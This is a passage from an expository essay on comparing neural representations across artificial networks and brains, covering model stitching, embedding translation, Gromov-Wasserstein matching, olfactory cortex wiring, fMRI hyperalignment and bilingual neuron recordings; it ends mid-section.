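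In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found a different problem by testing ten convolutional networks and ten transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They checked whether each method rates a layer as most similar to itself, and whether it can identify the corresponding layer in a second network that differs only in its random starting weights.

| Method | Finds the same layer: convolutional | Finds the same layer: transformer | Finds the corresponding layer: convolutional | Finds the corresponding layer: transformer |
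|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy after stitching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by distance between patterns | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to tell a layer's normal patterns from abnormal ones. Task loss matching mostly produced abnormal patterns, and in many cases the detector could separate them completely from normal ones. This sometimes happened even when the connector joined a layer to itself and started as the identity, which already worked perfectly.

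### Controls for a trained connector

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which mostly avoids abnormal patterns but doesn't fully solve the problem that Smith and colleagues raised. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg stitched a network that relied on the colour of added pixels into one trained on ordinary photographs. Every fitting method they tried, including direct matching, made the two networks look very similar in the deep layers. Late layers tend to place all pictures of cats close together, so a connector can probably get near the right pattern just by reaching the right cluster.

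*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests another control, stitching from an untrained network with random weights, to measure how much the connector learns by itself. The paper also proves that kernel alignment, a measure closely related to CKA, limits the error after stitching. This result shows that similar geometry leads to a successful stitch, so it can't be used to infer similar geometry from a stitch that works.

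Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a more demanding control. They start with random noise and adjust it until the sender responds to it almost exactly as it responds to a real photograph, say of a cat. They do this for the whole training set, then fit the connector to turn the sender's responses to the resulting images into the receiver's. They test it on ordinary photographs. If the receiver also responds to the adjusted noise as it would to the cat, the connector learns a normal translation. If the receiver instead responds as it would to meaningless noise, the connector learns to turn the sender's pattern for a cat into the receiver's pattern for noise, so it fails on real photographs of cats.

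With this control, agreement between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary one fell to chance. With less extreme senders, agreement fell more steeply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's. When the researchers fitted the connector to the correct labels instead, the pixel-reading network still stitched well. The adjusted images therefore contained the information the sender needed, so poor images can't explain the failure.

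The control may be too strict for some purposes, because it penalises two networks for disagreeing about noise-like images that neither would receive in use. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their method against. They tested it only on image classifiers.

It is also unclear what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity consider task loss matching suitable for demonstrating a lack of similarity, since a method this permissive should succeed if any method can. Smith and colleagues point out that the training may have missed a good connector. They used only 20 rounds of training and no tuning, so more training or tuning might reverse their own failures, such as noise entering the ImageNet network at its early layers.

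### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Moschella and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid training a connector. They choose some inputs as anchors, run them through both systems, and describe every other input by its similarity to the anchors. If x is an input's activation pattern and a₁ to a_K are the patterns for K anchors, the relative representation is

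r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_K)],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two patterns. The original axes disappear from the description.

The glove from the earlier example shows how this works, with the key and the shoe as anchors. In code A the glove is at (3, 4), the key at (3, 0) and the shoe at (0, 4), so the relative representation of the glove is (0.6, 0.8). Code B rotates everything by 90 degrees and puts the glove at (−4, 3), but its relative representation is still (0.6, 0.8). Code C stretches the first axis of code A fourfold, which changes the glove's relative representation to (0.95, 0.32).

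If a researcher trains a receiver on relative representations from the start, they can swap in a different sender without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that this works for models with different random starting weights or designs. It also works across languages if each anchor is a text paired with its translation.

A successful swap is better evidence of shared geometry than a successful trained connector, because nothing in the procedure can adapt to the task or undo a stretch like the one in C. But the researcher still has to supply paired anchors. The method also discards the length of each pattern, so it loses any information that a system represents by length, such as certainty. Moschella and colleagues leave open how the choice of anchors affects what the description can represent.

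### Translating text embeddings without pairs

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby points. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translate between the embeddings of two models without a single passage that both have embedded. Their method, vec2vec, gets a million embeddings from each model, all of different passages. It maps both sets into a shared space and from there into either model's space. Training enforces four requirements:

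- A second network, called a discriminator, should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones. A further discriminator does the same in the shared space.
- Mapping an embedding into the shared space and back should return the original.
- Translating it into the other model's space and back should also return the original.
- The dot products between embeddings should stay the same after translation.

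The discriminators alone would accept a translation that put passages about cooking where the other model puts passages about football, as long as the whole cloud of points had the right shape. The dot-product requirement helps rule this out by preserving the relations between passages. For one pair of models, removing any one of the dot-product requirement, the round trip between models, or the discriminator in the shared space reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%.

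Accuracy here means how often a translated embedding is closer to the correct passage's embedding than to any other candidate's. There were 8,192 candidates in most tests and 800 in the test with tweets. Three of the five main models derive from the same pretrained language model, BERT, and their embeddings match almost perfectly without translation. Translation is therefore better tested between models derived from different pretrained models, and the first three rows below include only such pairs.

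| Test | Accuracy across pairs of models |
|---|---|
| Search questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Into CLIP, a model trained on images and text | 0–35% |
| Out of CLIP | 0–72% |

Even the poor results for medical records are usually far better than chance. In the worst case, the correct record ranked about 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th for random guessing. But the translation is clearly less universal than the first row suggests.

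Training is also unreliable. With different random starting weights, only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 between related ones. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs. Anyone without paired passages to check against would need another way to tell which run had worked.

They also tested whether the translations were usable by translating embeddings of 50 company emails into a known model's space and applying an existing method for reconstructing text. For some pairs of models, the language model GPT-4o judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email. The criterion is lenient, because any information counted, but the result is worrying for anyone who stores embeddings assuming that outsiders can't read them.

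### Pairing two sets by their internal distances

Gromov-Wasserstein matching looks for the correspondence itself. It takes a dissimilarity matrix for each system and searches for the pairing that makes the two matrices agree best. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* gives the objective as

GWD = min Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l, and the minimum over all allowed tables Γ. Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the first system, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in the second. Γᵢₖ is the share of item i that the method assigns to item k. Every item has a fixed total to share out, so the method can't pile everything onto one convenient partner. If it pairs i with k and j with l, it pays a cost unless the distance between i and j equals the distance between k and l.

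The distances between the cup, the key and the shoe are 3, 4 and 5 in both A and B. The correct pairing has no mismatch, and each of the five wrong pairings has a total squared mismatch of between 2 and 8, so the method finds the correct pairing without labels. It picks a wrong pairing between A and C, even though a linear map links the two codes, because swapping the key and the shoe lowers the total squared mismatch from about 140 to about 124.

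Jha and colleagues tried this method on text embeddings under favourable conditions, with both models embedding the same 8,192 passages. It matched almost none of them correctly when the models were unrelated. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found that the geometries of such models are similar enough to match, using a similar objective on far fewer items. He groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and pairs the cluster centres across models by comparing how similar each centre is to the others in its own model. He repeats this 30 times and uses the paired centres as anchors, as in relative representations. With these anchors he gives each passage a rough counterpart, an average of 50 neighbours in the other space. He then fits a rotation to these rough pairs by Procrustes alignment, and refines it by repeating the matching and fitting.

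This took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. The method used about 52,000 training passages in total instead of two million, and its accuracy was 96% to 100% for every pair of models. The low result for Gromov-Wasserstein matching was therefore probably a failure of the search, since the number of possible pairings grows very quickly with the number of items.

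Dar's result is also more informative about the codes than vec2vec's, because the vec2vec translator is a nonlinear network that could match spaces with different shapes, while Dar's map is linear and close to a rotation. The mapped embeddings were close enough to their true counterparts to pick out one passage among 8,192, but the codes were still far from identical. After Dar subtracted each model's average embedding, the average cosine between a translated embedding and its true counterpart was between 0.49 and 0.71. His experiments also used only the kind of text on which vec2vec did best.

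### Is my red your red?

Researchers usually compare two people's experiences of colour by assuming that the same sample produces corresponding experiences in both, then checking whether the similarities agree. *Is my "red" your "red"?* points out that this assumption excludes from the start the possibility that one person's red is another's blue. Gromov-Wasserstein matching can compare the two people's experiences without making that assumption.

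In the journal version of *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) applied the method to people's judgements of how similar pairs of colours look, using 93 colours. Using only the similarity judgements, the method paired the colours correctly between groups of people with typical colour vision, but it failed between those groups and a group of colour-blind people.

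Kawakita and colleagues (2023) also compared people with GPT-4. Their paper, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, gives figures for the colour-blind group.

| Compared with the colour-blind group | Correlation between similarities | Colours paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People with typical colour vision | 0.57 | 7.53% |
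| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 1.08% |

With 93 colours, these percentages correspond to seven correct pairs and one correct pair, respectively. A random pairing would also get one right on average, so the match with GPT-4 was no better than guessing, even though its correlation was higher. A conventional comparison would have shown fairly similar structures in both cases. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that the subtle changes caused by red-green colour deficiency were enough to prevent a match.

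The two groups' colour structures are correlated, so the failure doesn't show that they are entirely different. The best pairing can be wrong even for closely related codes, as with A and C. A match can also be partial. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared people's visual judgements of materials with their verbal descriptions and found that the two structures matched by broad category but not item by item.

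The success between groups with typical vision is harder to dismiss. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair 93 colours, so matching most of them by luck is practically impossible. But the finding is about groups, whose averages can be stable even if their members differ. According to IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, *New Scientist* called the study "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same subjective experiences of colour. The study compared judgements of similarity, so that claim goes beyond the data unless similarity relations determine what an experience is like, which philosophers who discuss inverted colour experience dispute.

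### What the pairs contribute

When researchers supply the pairs, they decide in advance which patterns correspond, and the fit only has to find a map consistent with those pairs. If a directly matched map also predicts the receiver's patterns for new and varied inputs, a linear readout can recover the receiver's distinctions from the sender's code. Task loss matching supports a weaker conclusion, because the sender's code may only need to separate the classes. The two codes don't have to share a geometry in either case.

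Without pairs, the correspondence has to be found from the relations among each system's patterns. This works only if the two systems have similar geometries that are irregular enough for each item to have a recognisable position. Success is therefore considerably stronger evidence of shared structure than a stitched network's accuracy. The choice of data still gave some help with the matching, because Jha and colleagues, like Dar, drew both sets of passages from the same collection, and Kawakita and colleagues showed everyone the same colours.

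Matching two codes without known pairs doesn't remove confounds either. Dujmović and colleagues' pixel-reading networks respond to different features than ordinary networks do, but the two kinds share a geometry. If that geometry were irregular enough, Gromov-Wasserstein matching would pair their patterns correctly without any labels, despite the difference in features.

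## What is shared between the brains of different individuals

Two animals of the same species have much the same sense organs and live in much the same world, so their brains may well arrange smells, faces or words in similar ways. But their neurons don't necessarily correspond one to one, and in the part of the brain that handles smell, they largely don't.

### Random wiring in smell

In a mouse's nose, cells with the same type of smell receptor send signals to the same small clusters, known as glomeruli, in the olfactory bulb. The glomeruli have much the same layout in every mouse. At the next stage, the piriform cortex, this order seems to disappear. Each cortical neuron receives input from a seemingly random set of glomeruli, and the neurons that respond to a given smell are scattered across the cortex.

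Two smells that are alike in one mouse's cortex are also related in another's, even if every mouse has its own random connections. A small example shows why. Suppose there are ten glomeruli, and each cortical neuron connects to two of them at random and fires only if both are active. Lemon activates glomeruli 1 to 4, orange activates 2 to 5, and pine activates 3, 4, 6 and 7. Of the 45 possible pairs of glomeruli, six lie entirely within lemon's four, so in a cortex of 900 neurons, lemon activates about 120. Orange and pine also activate about 120 each.

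| Pair of smells | Active glomeruli in common, out of 4 | Responding neurons in common, out of about 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon and orange | 3 | About 60 |
| Lemon and pine | 2 | About 20 |

A second animal has an independently drawn set of connections, so knowing which neurons respond to lemon in the first animal doesn't help find them in the second. But in both animals, about 60 neurons respond to both lemon and orange, and about 20 respond to both lemon and pine. The overlap between lemon and orange falls from three quarters in the bulb to a half in these neurons, and the overlap between lemon and pine falls from a half to a sixth, but lemon still overlaps more with orange than with pine.

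Something similar holds for neurons that add up their inputs with random positive and negative weights. Let dᵢ be the difference between two smells in the activity of glomerulus i. The responses of a neuron with weights wᵢ to the two smells then differ by Σwᵢdᵢ. Squaring this sum gives terms of the form wᵢ²dᵢ² and cross terms of the form wᵢwⱼdᵢdⱼ. If the weights are independent and average zero, the cross terms cancel out over many neurons, leaving an average of

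σ² Σ dᵢ²,

where σ² is the average squared weight. This is the squared distance between the two smells in the bulb, multiplied by a constant that is the same for every pair of smells. Two animals with completely different weights therefore end up with nearly the same geometry, apart from an overall scale. The match improves with the number of neurons. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the typical error in a squared distance is about 20% with 50 neurons and 2% with 5,000.

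*Odor Perception on the Two Sides of the Brain* (Schaffer, Stettler and colleagues, 2018) uses imaging in living animals and a mathematical model to argue that the piriform cortex works this way. Correlations between smells are preserved from the olfactory bulb to the cortex, as random wiring predicts. The patterns for a smell should differ even between the two hemispheres of one brain, since each has its own random connections. The model may also explain why the piriform cortex is so large. According to Neuroscience News' *A Rose is a Rose is a Rose*, scientists could account for only about 50,000 of its roughly one million neurons in humans. In the model, telling smells apart takes far fewer neurons than the cortex has, but consistently treating similar smells alike may take all of them.

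Even a random, untrained cortex passes on the geometry of its input, so two brains can share a geometry just because they have the same receptors. The same could happen in vision, where everyone in an experiment sees the same pictures through similar eyes. So a shared geometry is weak evidence of shared learning unless it differs from the geometry of the input.

### How two brains can agree about a smell

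An animal's behaviour depends on the cells that read these patterns. Suppose one such cell learns to respond to lemon by strengthening its connections from the 120 or so neurons that lemon activates. Orange will then drive the cell about half as strongly as lemon does, and pine about a sixth as strongly. The same happens in a second animal through different neurons. Both animals treat orange as more similar to lemon than pine is, although neither has learned anything about orange or pine.

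In Schaffer and colleagues' model, the readout cells of two cortices responded similarly to new smells if both cortices had trained on one smell in common. Otherwise, their responses were unrelated. Schaffer concluded that "even the tiniest bit of common experience" is enough to make two brains respond similarly.

Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, dispute that shared experience is necessary. In insects, about 2,000 Kenyon cells play a role similar to that of the piriform neurons. They simulated pairs of flies with different random connections and gave each pair 100 odours. The responses of corresponding Kenyon cells were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. But the responses of an output cell that added up the activity of half the Kenyon cells had a correlation of 0.98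 between flies, without any training. In real locusts, the responses of one identifiable output cell to six odours had an average correlation of 0.66 between individuals.

The main difference between the two models is that Schaffer and colleagues adjusted each readout cell's incoming weights to average zero. When Mittal and colleagues removed this step from the model, the untrained cortices agreed too. With weights that average zero, an overall rise in activity largely cancels out, so the readout depends on which neurons are active. With positive weights, it depends mostly on how many are active and how strongly. Some odours excite more Kenyon cells than others in any fly, so the readouts agree across flies. But this agreement concerns only the total response to an odour, and two flies could share it while disagreeing about which odours are alike.

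Mittal and colleagues also argue that learning makes individuals less alike. Output cells are more similar across flies with a mutation that impairs learning than across normal flies, and adding learning to the simulation made the simulated flies less similar. But each simulated fly learned its own random selection of odours, while Schaffer and colleagues trained both cortices on the same selection. The results are compatible if learning the same odours makes brains more alike and learning different odours makes them less so.

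### Recordings that depart from the random model

Testing these ideas requires recordings from many neurons at once. Endo, Tsuchimoto and Kazama (2020), in *Synthesis of Conserved Odor Object Representations in a Random, Divergent-Convergent Network*, imaged the fly's mushroom body, which contains the Kenyon cells. According to RIKEN's *flies can recognize groups of odors*, they recorded all 2,000 or so cells together, whereas earlier studies had covered less than 5% of them. They presented 15 odours, alone and in mixtures. The cells' response patterns formed clusters for mixtures and for groups of odours, and the clusters were similar from fly to fly. A mathematical model of the circuit reproduced these clusters.

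Other work on flies fits the random model less well. Yang, O'Connell and colleagues also found a geometry that flies share (*Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships*), but it differed significantly from what a randomly connected network should produce. Odours that often occur together in natural sources had more similar patterns than their chemistry would suggest. The wiring itself may be only partly random. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* reports that food-odour inputs spread across all classes of Kenyon cell, while pheromone inputs converge on one class.

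In *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odor space*, Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues (2020) recorded cortical responses in mice to three sets of 22 odours, with three mice for each set. Using the distances between responses to different odours in some mice, they could identify odours from the responses of another mouse better than chance. This worked better in the deeper of two cortical layers, where the neurons have more connections with one another.

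The shared geometry in that deeper layer differed from the bulb's. Signals from the bulb grouped most odours by the length of their carbon chains, whereas the deeper layer grouped them by chemical family, such as ketones or esters. Pashkovski and colleagues passed the bulb's signals through a simulated random network, which preserved many of the relationships between odours but didn't produce the tight clusters or the grouping by chemical family. They also measured which odours mice treat as similar, by checking whether a mouse that has lost interest in one odour investigates another. The deeper layer matched these judgements better than the bulb did. The mice therefore share more than their receptors can account for, and what they share is related to their behaviour.

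### Rotating one person's responses onto another's

Researchers can't image thousands of single neurons in healthy people, so most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow. The simplest way to combine people's scans is to warp each brain to a standard shape and assume that the same location has the same function in everyone. This assumption is only roughly true, so Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment in 2011.

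*Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes the procedure. Everyone watches the same film, and each person's responses trace a path through a space with one axis per voxel. One person's path serves as the first reference. Procrustes alignment rotates a second person's path onto it, and the average of the two becomes the reference for a third person. This repeats until the whole group is included. Realigning everyone to the resulting average gives the final template, and each person's rotation can then map their new data into the common space. In this study, participants watched a nature documentary. The researchers fitted the rotations to three quarters of the scans and applied them to the remaining quarter.

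Researchers usually test an alignment between brains by using other people's brain responses to identify what one person was watching. *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* used scans of people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. After fitting the alignment to half of the film, the researchers took an 18-second segment from the other half and compared one person's response with the average of everyone else's. The identification was correct if the person's response matched the others' average for that segment better than their average for any other segment. Identification was about twice as accurate with a newer variant of hyperalignment as with matching by anatomy alone.

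A rotation must therefore be able to remove much of the difference between people's scans. But recognising a segment of an adventure film takes fairly little information, since segments differ in brightness, movement and the number of faces. The alignment can also create some of the agreement. Versions of it that cover the whole cortex align many small overlapping patches and combine the results, which can move signals across a patch's edge. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* mentions earlier evidence that this makes the geometry of small patches more consistent across people.

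In 2025, Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels aligned people's visual areas by how these areas respond to different parts of the visual field, without using colour. A classifier trained only on other people's responses to colours could then predict which colour a person was seeing. This worked because each colour evokes slightly stronger responses in certain parts of an area's map of the visual field, and people share this pattern. The similarity is in where the activity occurs, and like Kawakita and colleagues' matching of colour judgements, it leaves open whether two people's experiences of red are the same.

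### What a voxel leaves out

A voxel two millimetres across combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. In the smell example, lemon, orange and pine each activate about 120 of the 900 neurons. If one voxel covered the whole cortex, it would register the same activity for all three smells, and the scan would not show the geometry. Scanners can detect a code only to the extent that neurons with similar responses are close together.

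Even with clean data, comparing voxel patterns can make two brains look more alike or less alike than they are at the level of neurons. Two people may have similar voxel patterns because both have a patch of cortex that responds most strongly to faces, while the neurons within the patch distinguish individual faces in unrelated ways. Two brains with the same geometry at the level of neurons may also have different geometries at the level of voxels, because their neurons are arranged differently.

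### Electrodes in the visual cortex

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. Each electrode contact records the combined activity of nearby neurons, with more precise timing than a scanner. *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* (Lipman, Grossman and colleagues, 2025) used such recordings to compare 19 patients who had looked at pictures of faces, houses, tools, animals and other things. Contacts in similar places tended to respond alike, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.27 between distance and similarity.

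Lipman and colleagues then paired up the contacts of every two patients so that their responses matched as well as possible, and tested three hypotheses about what the patients share:

- The patterns themselves are the same, once each contact has its partner.
- The patterns are the same after a rotation, which preserves the relations between pictures.
- The patterns are the same after a linear map.

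Lipman and colleagues fitted each version to some of the pictures and tested it on the rest. They treated each category separately so that differences between categories, such as faces and houses, could not produce the match. Paired contacts had slightly similar patterns in most categories, and rotation improved the match considerably in every category. Linear maps necessarily fitted the training pictures best, but did worse than rotations on new pictures in 9 of 12 cases, a result of borderline significance (p = 0.05). The researchers conclude that relations between patterns, rather than the patterns themselves, carry the perceptual content that people share.

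The dataset is smaller than the paper's total of 244 contacts suggests, because that total adds up three sets of pictures and counts contacts twice for the 14 patients who saw two of them. There were 140 different contacts, or about seven per patient. With seven contacts, a rotation has 21 adjustable numbers and a linear map has 49, so the linear map may have done worse because there were too few pictures to fit it. Lipman and colleagues also attribute its poor performance to overfitting. The results therefore leave open whether one person's code is a stretched version of another's.

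The comparison between paired contacts and rotations has a more serious problem. Surgeons choose the sites for medical reasons, so two patients' contacts sample different spots. Even if two brains were identical neuron for neuron, seven contacts in one would have no exact partners among seven in the other, whereas a rotation could combine signals from several contacts to approximate a missing one. Lipman and colleagues ran simulations with more and fewer contacts, and the comparison favored the correct hypothesis each time. But the simulations of a shared pattern started from contacts that did correspond, so they don't appear to cover this case. The study gives good evidence that relations between pictures are similar across people, but much weaker evidence that the neurons' own responses are not.

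The brain may not use these relations between activation patterns. When a person looks at a picture, only the pattern for that picture is present. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the brain would compare it with absent patterns, and suggest that the connections within each region might do it.

### Similar geometry on different maps

The largest of these comparisons is a preprint by Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2026), *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*. They used scans of 414 people to measure both the geometry and the map of each cortical region. The map is where on the surface different responses occur. Neuroscientists often take differences between people's maps as a sign that their brains compute different things.

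In higher regions, people's geometries converged even though their maps varied greatly. People with more unusual maps also had more unusual geometries only in areas whose structure is tightly constrained, such as sensory and motor areas. Petre and colleagues found a parallel in artificial networks, which start from random weights and can end up with similar representations in different layouts if their design doesn't fix the layout. In Dennett's row of light bulbs, this would be like rearranging the bulbs rather than randomly reassigning the patterns.

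The sampling problem in the electrode study matters much less in this study of 414 people, because a scanner covers the whole of each region in everyone. The limits of voxels still apply, so convergence at this scale could mean that people's higher regions make the same broad distinctions, even if many finer ones differ.

### A different code or different knowledge

When two people's responses differ, they may have the same knowledge in different codes, or they may know different things. If a rotation removes the difference, probably only the codes differ. If it doesn't, either explanation remains possible, because systems with the same abilities can have different geometries, as the two "exclusive or" networks did. Researchers then need independent evidence of what each person knows, such as how they judge, remember or describe things. The patients in the electrode study only had to press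 a button when a picture was repeated, which would reveal very little about what they knew. Comparing maps with geometries, as Petre and colleagues did, separates layout from geometry but can't show why two geometries differ.

Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, analysed scans of 42 people who had watched four short films. For each pair of people, they used three of the films to find weighted sums of voxels that matched between the two brains, much as canonical correlation analysis does. They found more than a hundred of these matches, ordered from the strongest down. The early ones capture broad patterns of activity and the later ones capture finer detail. They then used the fourth film to check how strongly each pair of sums still varied together.

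This gave every pair of people a score at each level of detail. The scores from one group of films agreed with those from another in all the regions studied, and at every level down to the hundredth and beyond, which would not happen if they were mostly noise. They still agreed after Han and Bonner removed whatever they could predict from a simple voxel-by-voxel comparison. A pair's scores also differed between levels, so two people could be alike in the broad patterns and unlike in the finer ones. Since the method had already found the best alignment for each pair, a rotation would not remove these differences.

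After each film, the participants described what they remembered, and Han and Bonner used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions were. People with more similar brain responses gave more similar descriptions. In the higher regions, this was true of both the fine detail and the broad patterns in the responses. In early visual areas, the link with fine detail disappeared once Han and Bonner removed the voxel-by-voxel similarity, which would make sense if those areas respond more to what is on the screen than to how the viewer interprets it.

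The link with memory suggests that some of these differences are in what people took in, not only in how their brains encoded it. Differences in attention could also produce this link. A drowsy viewer would share weaker signals with everyone during every film and have less to say about the films afterwards. Han and Bonner corrected for head movement, and removing the voxel-by-voxel similarity probably removes part of any such effect, but they did not measure alertness directly.

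### Disagreement about concepts

*Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (2025) compares how different people's brains represent the meanings of words. Twenty-four people listened to the same stories in a scanner. For each person, the researchers built an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from what is being said, and used it to recover how that person's brain represented hundreds of concepts. These representations differed systematically between people, most of all in regions that represent social information.

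The researchers suggest that these differences may reflect each person's beliefs and experience, since social regions are thought to combine those with sensory information. This is plausible, as a listener who distrusts lawyers might well respond differently to a story about one. But an encoding model describes only brain responses, and two people could agree entirely about lawyers while their brains encode the concept differently. To tell whether the differences reflect beliefs, researchers would need to find out what the same listeners think of the concepts their brains encode differently.

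*Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* measured how much 20 adults agreed about 90 words, using their ratings of how the words' meanings are related and the brain activity each word evoked. By both measures, people differed more on abstract words than on concrete ones. The size of the difference depended on how much sensory experience and how much language people associate with a word. People may differ more on "justice" than on "hammer" because they learned "justice" from very different conversations, while most learned "hammer" from similar objects.

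Among these human studies, this one gives the best evidence of a difference in knowledge, because a difference in neural code alone would not change the ratings. But people may also be less consistent in their own ratings of abstract words. If someone's rating of "justice" changes from day to day, two people's ratings will also differ, even if neither person has a settled meaning that the other lacks. Having each person rate the words twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency.

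### Experience and inheritance

Pashkovski and colleagues could control their mice's experience of odours, which isn't possible with people's experience of a concept such as justice. They exposed some mice to a mixture of two chemical families, short-chain ketones and short-chain aldehydes, without rewarding or training them. In the deeper layer of the cortex, the patterns for these two families became more alike than in mice without the exposure. Each group had only three mice, but the patterns for two control pairs of families showed no such change. So two animals with the same receptors can develop different geometries because they have smelled different things.

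Petre and colleagues looked for a human counterpart by comparing twins in data from 394 people. The maps on the cortex were more heritable than the geometries, and the geometries were sensitive to the environment people grew up in. If this holds up, genes have more influence on where responses occur in the brain, while experience has more influence on how those responses are arranged relative to one another. People's geometries might then converge partly because people grow up among similar things. However, measurement noise could explain part of the gap in heritability. Noise in a scan makes any trait look less heritable, so if the estimates of geometry are noisier than those of the maps, the geometries would look less heritable even if genes influenced both equally.

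## The same meaning in two languages, in brains and in language models

Studying a person equally fluent in two languages makes it easier to tell a difference in neural code from a difference in knowledge. That person knows that "dog" and "perro" mean the same thing, so if the two words evoke different neural responses, a difference in knowledge is probably not the cause. Researchers can also take the word pairs they compare from a bilingual dictionary.

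### English and Spanish in the hippocampus

In *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, Xinyuan Yan and colleagues recorded single neurons in the hippocampus of four epilepsy patients who had spoken both English and Spanish since early childhood. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain, best known for its role in memory. All four patients listened to about two hours of stories and podcasts in matching English and Spanish versions, and two of them also read 99 matched phrases aloud and talked freely with native speakers of each language (Dolan, 2026, *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages*).

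*Single neuron recordings of bilinguals performing in a continuous recognition memory task* reports earlier recordings from Spanish-English speakers, who saw a list of words in both languages and judged whether each had already appeared. Yan's team used continuous speech, which provides thousands of words in context, so they could compare how whole vocabularies are arranged.

The team first looked for neurons that respond similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". They found some, which they call cross-language neurons, but usually only a few in every hundred (Yan, 2026, *The tower that never fell*). Most of the others responded to one set of meanings in English and an almost unrelated set in Spanish.

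They then compared the distances between activation patterns for English words with those for their translations, and found that the distances were largely preserved. Codes A and B from the earlier example show how this can happen when single neurons don't match. Let A be the responses of two neurons to "cup", "key" and "shoe", measured as changes from their usual firing rate, and let B be the responses of the same neurons to "taza", "llave" and "zapato". The first neuron fires more than usual for "key", less than usual for "zapato", and at its usual rate for "shoe" and "llave". The distances between the three patterns are 3, 4 and 5 in both languages.

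The researchers also fitted a rotation from English responses to Spanish ones and used it to predict the response to a Spanish word they had left out of the fit. Dolan describes these predictions as accurate. Accurate predictions for left-out words are better evidence than a good fit to the word pairs used to find the rotation.

The team repeated the analysis without the cross-language neurons to check whether those neurons alone had produced the match. The shared geometry remained, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, so it must be spread over many neurons whose individual responses differ between the languages. But the researchers only removed the cross-language neurons from the data and didn't silence them in the patients, so the result doesn't show that a person could translate without them.

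Nearly the same neurons contribute to both languages, and to nearly the same degree, so something must keep the languages from interfering with each other. Yan suggests that each language has its own "readout axes", the directions in the space of activity along which other cells would pick up its meanings. A rotation alone isn't enough to prevent interference. In the two-neuron example, "llave" (key) produces the pattern (0, 3), which is close to the English pattern for "shoe", (0, 4), so a cell that had learned to respond to "shoe" would also respond to "llave". With hundreds of neurons, the two languages could use directions that barely overlap. However, the recordings came from the hippocampus, and it is unknown whether any cells that receive its output read its activity this way.

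Some of the match may also come from properties other than meaning. A word and its translation are usually about equally common and belong to the same part of speech. One of Yan's examples of a cross-language neuron fires a lot for "friends" and "amigos" but not for "and" and "y". If many neurons only separated short, common words like "and" from nouns, the distances would still agree across languages. Agreement among nouns of similar frequency, such as "cat", "dog" and "door", would be more convincing evidence of shared meaning.

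Four patients is a very small sample, and the team recorded one of them under general anaesthesia, after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe. Dolan notes that this patient's data largely matched the others'. If so, at least some of the geometry doesn't depend on consciously following the story. English and Spanish are closely related, and all four patients learned both by about age five, so the findings may not extend to less similar languages or to people who learn a second language as adults.

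Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) summarises scans of people who read stories in English and Chinese, two unrelated languages. The brain's representations of meaning were largely shared, but each language systematically altered the finer detail. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* reports recordings from electrodes on the brains of eight Spanish-English bilinguals. At 64 of 67 electrodes, the responses to acoustic features of speech were significantly correlated between the two languages. Unlike the hippocampal neurons, these recording sites kept their preferences across languages, although an electrode, like a voxel, could hide differences between neurons.

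### One story in three languages

Researchers also need to know whether speakers of different languages share meanings when no single brain has had to connect the languages. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used scans of 49 English speakers, 35 Chinese speakers and just under 30 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. They matched about 1,650 sentences across the three versions.

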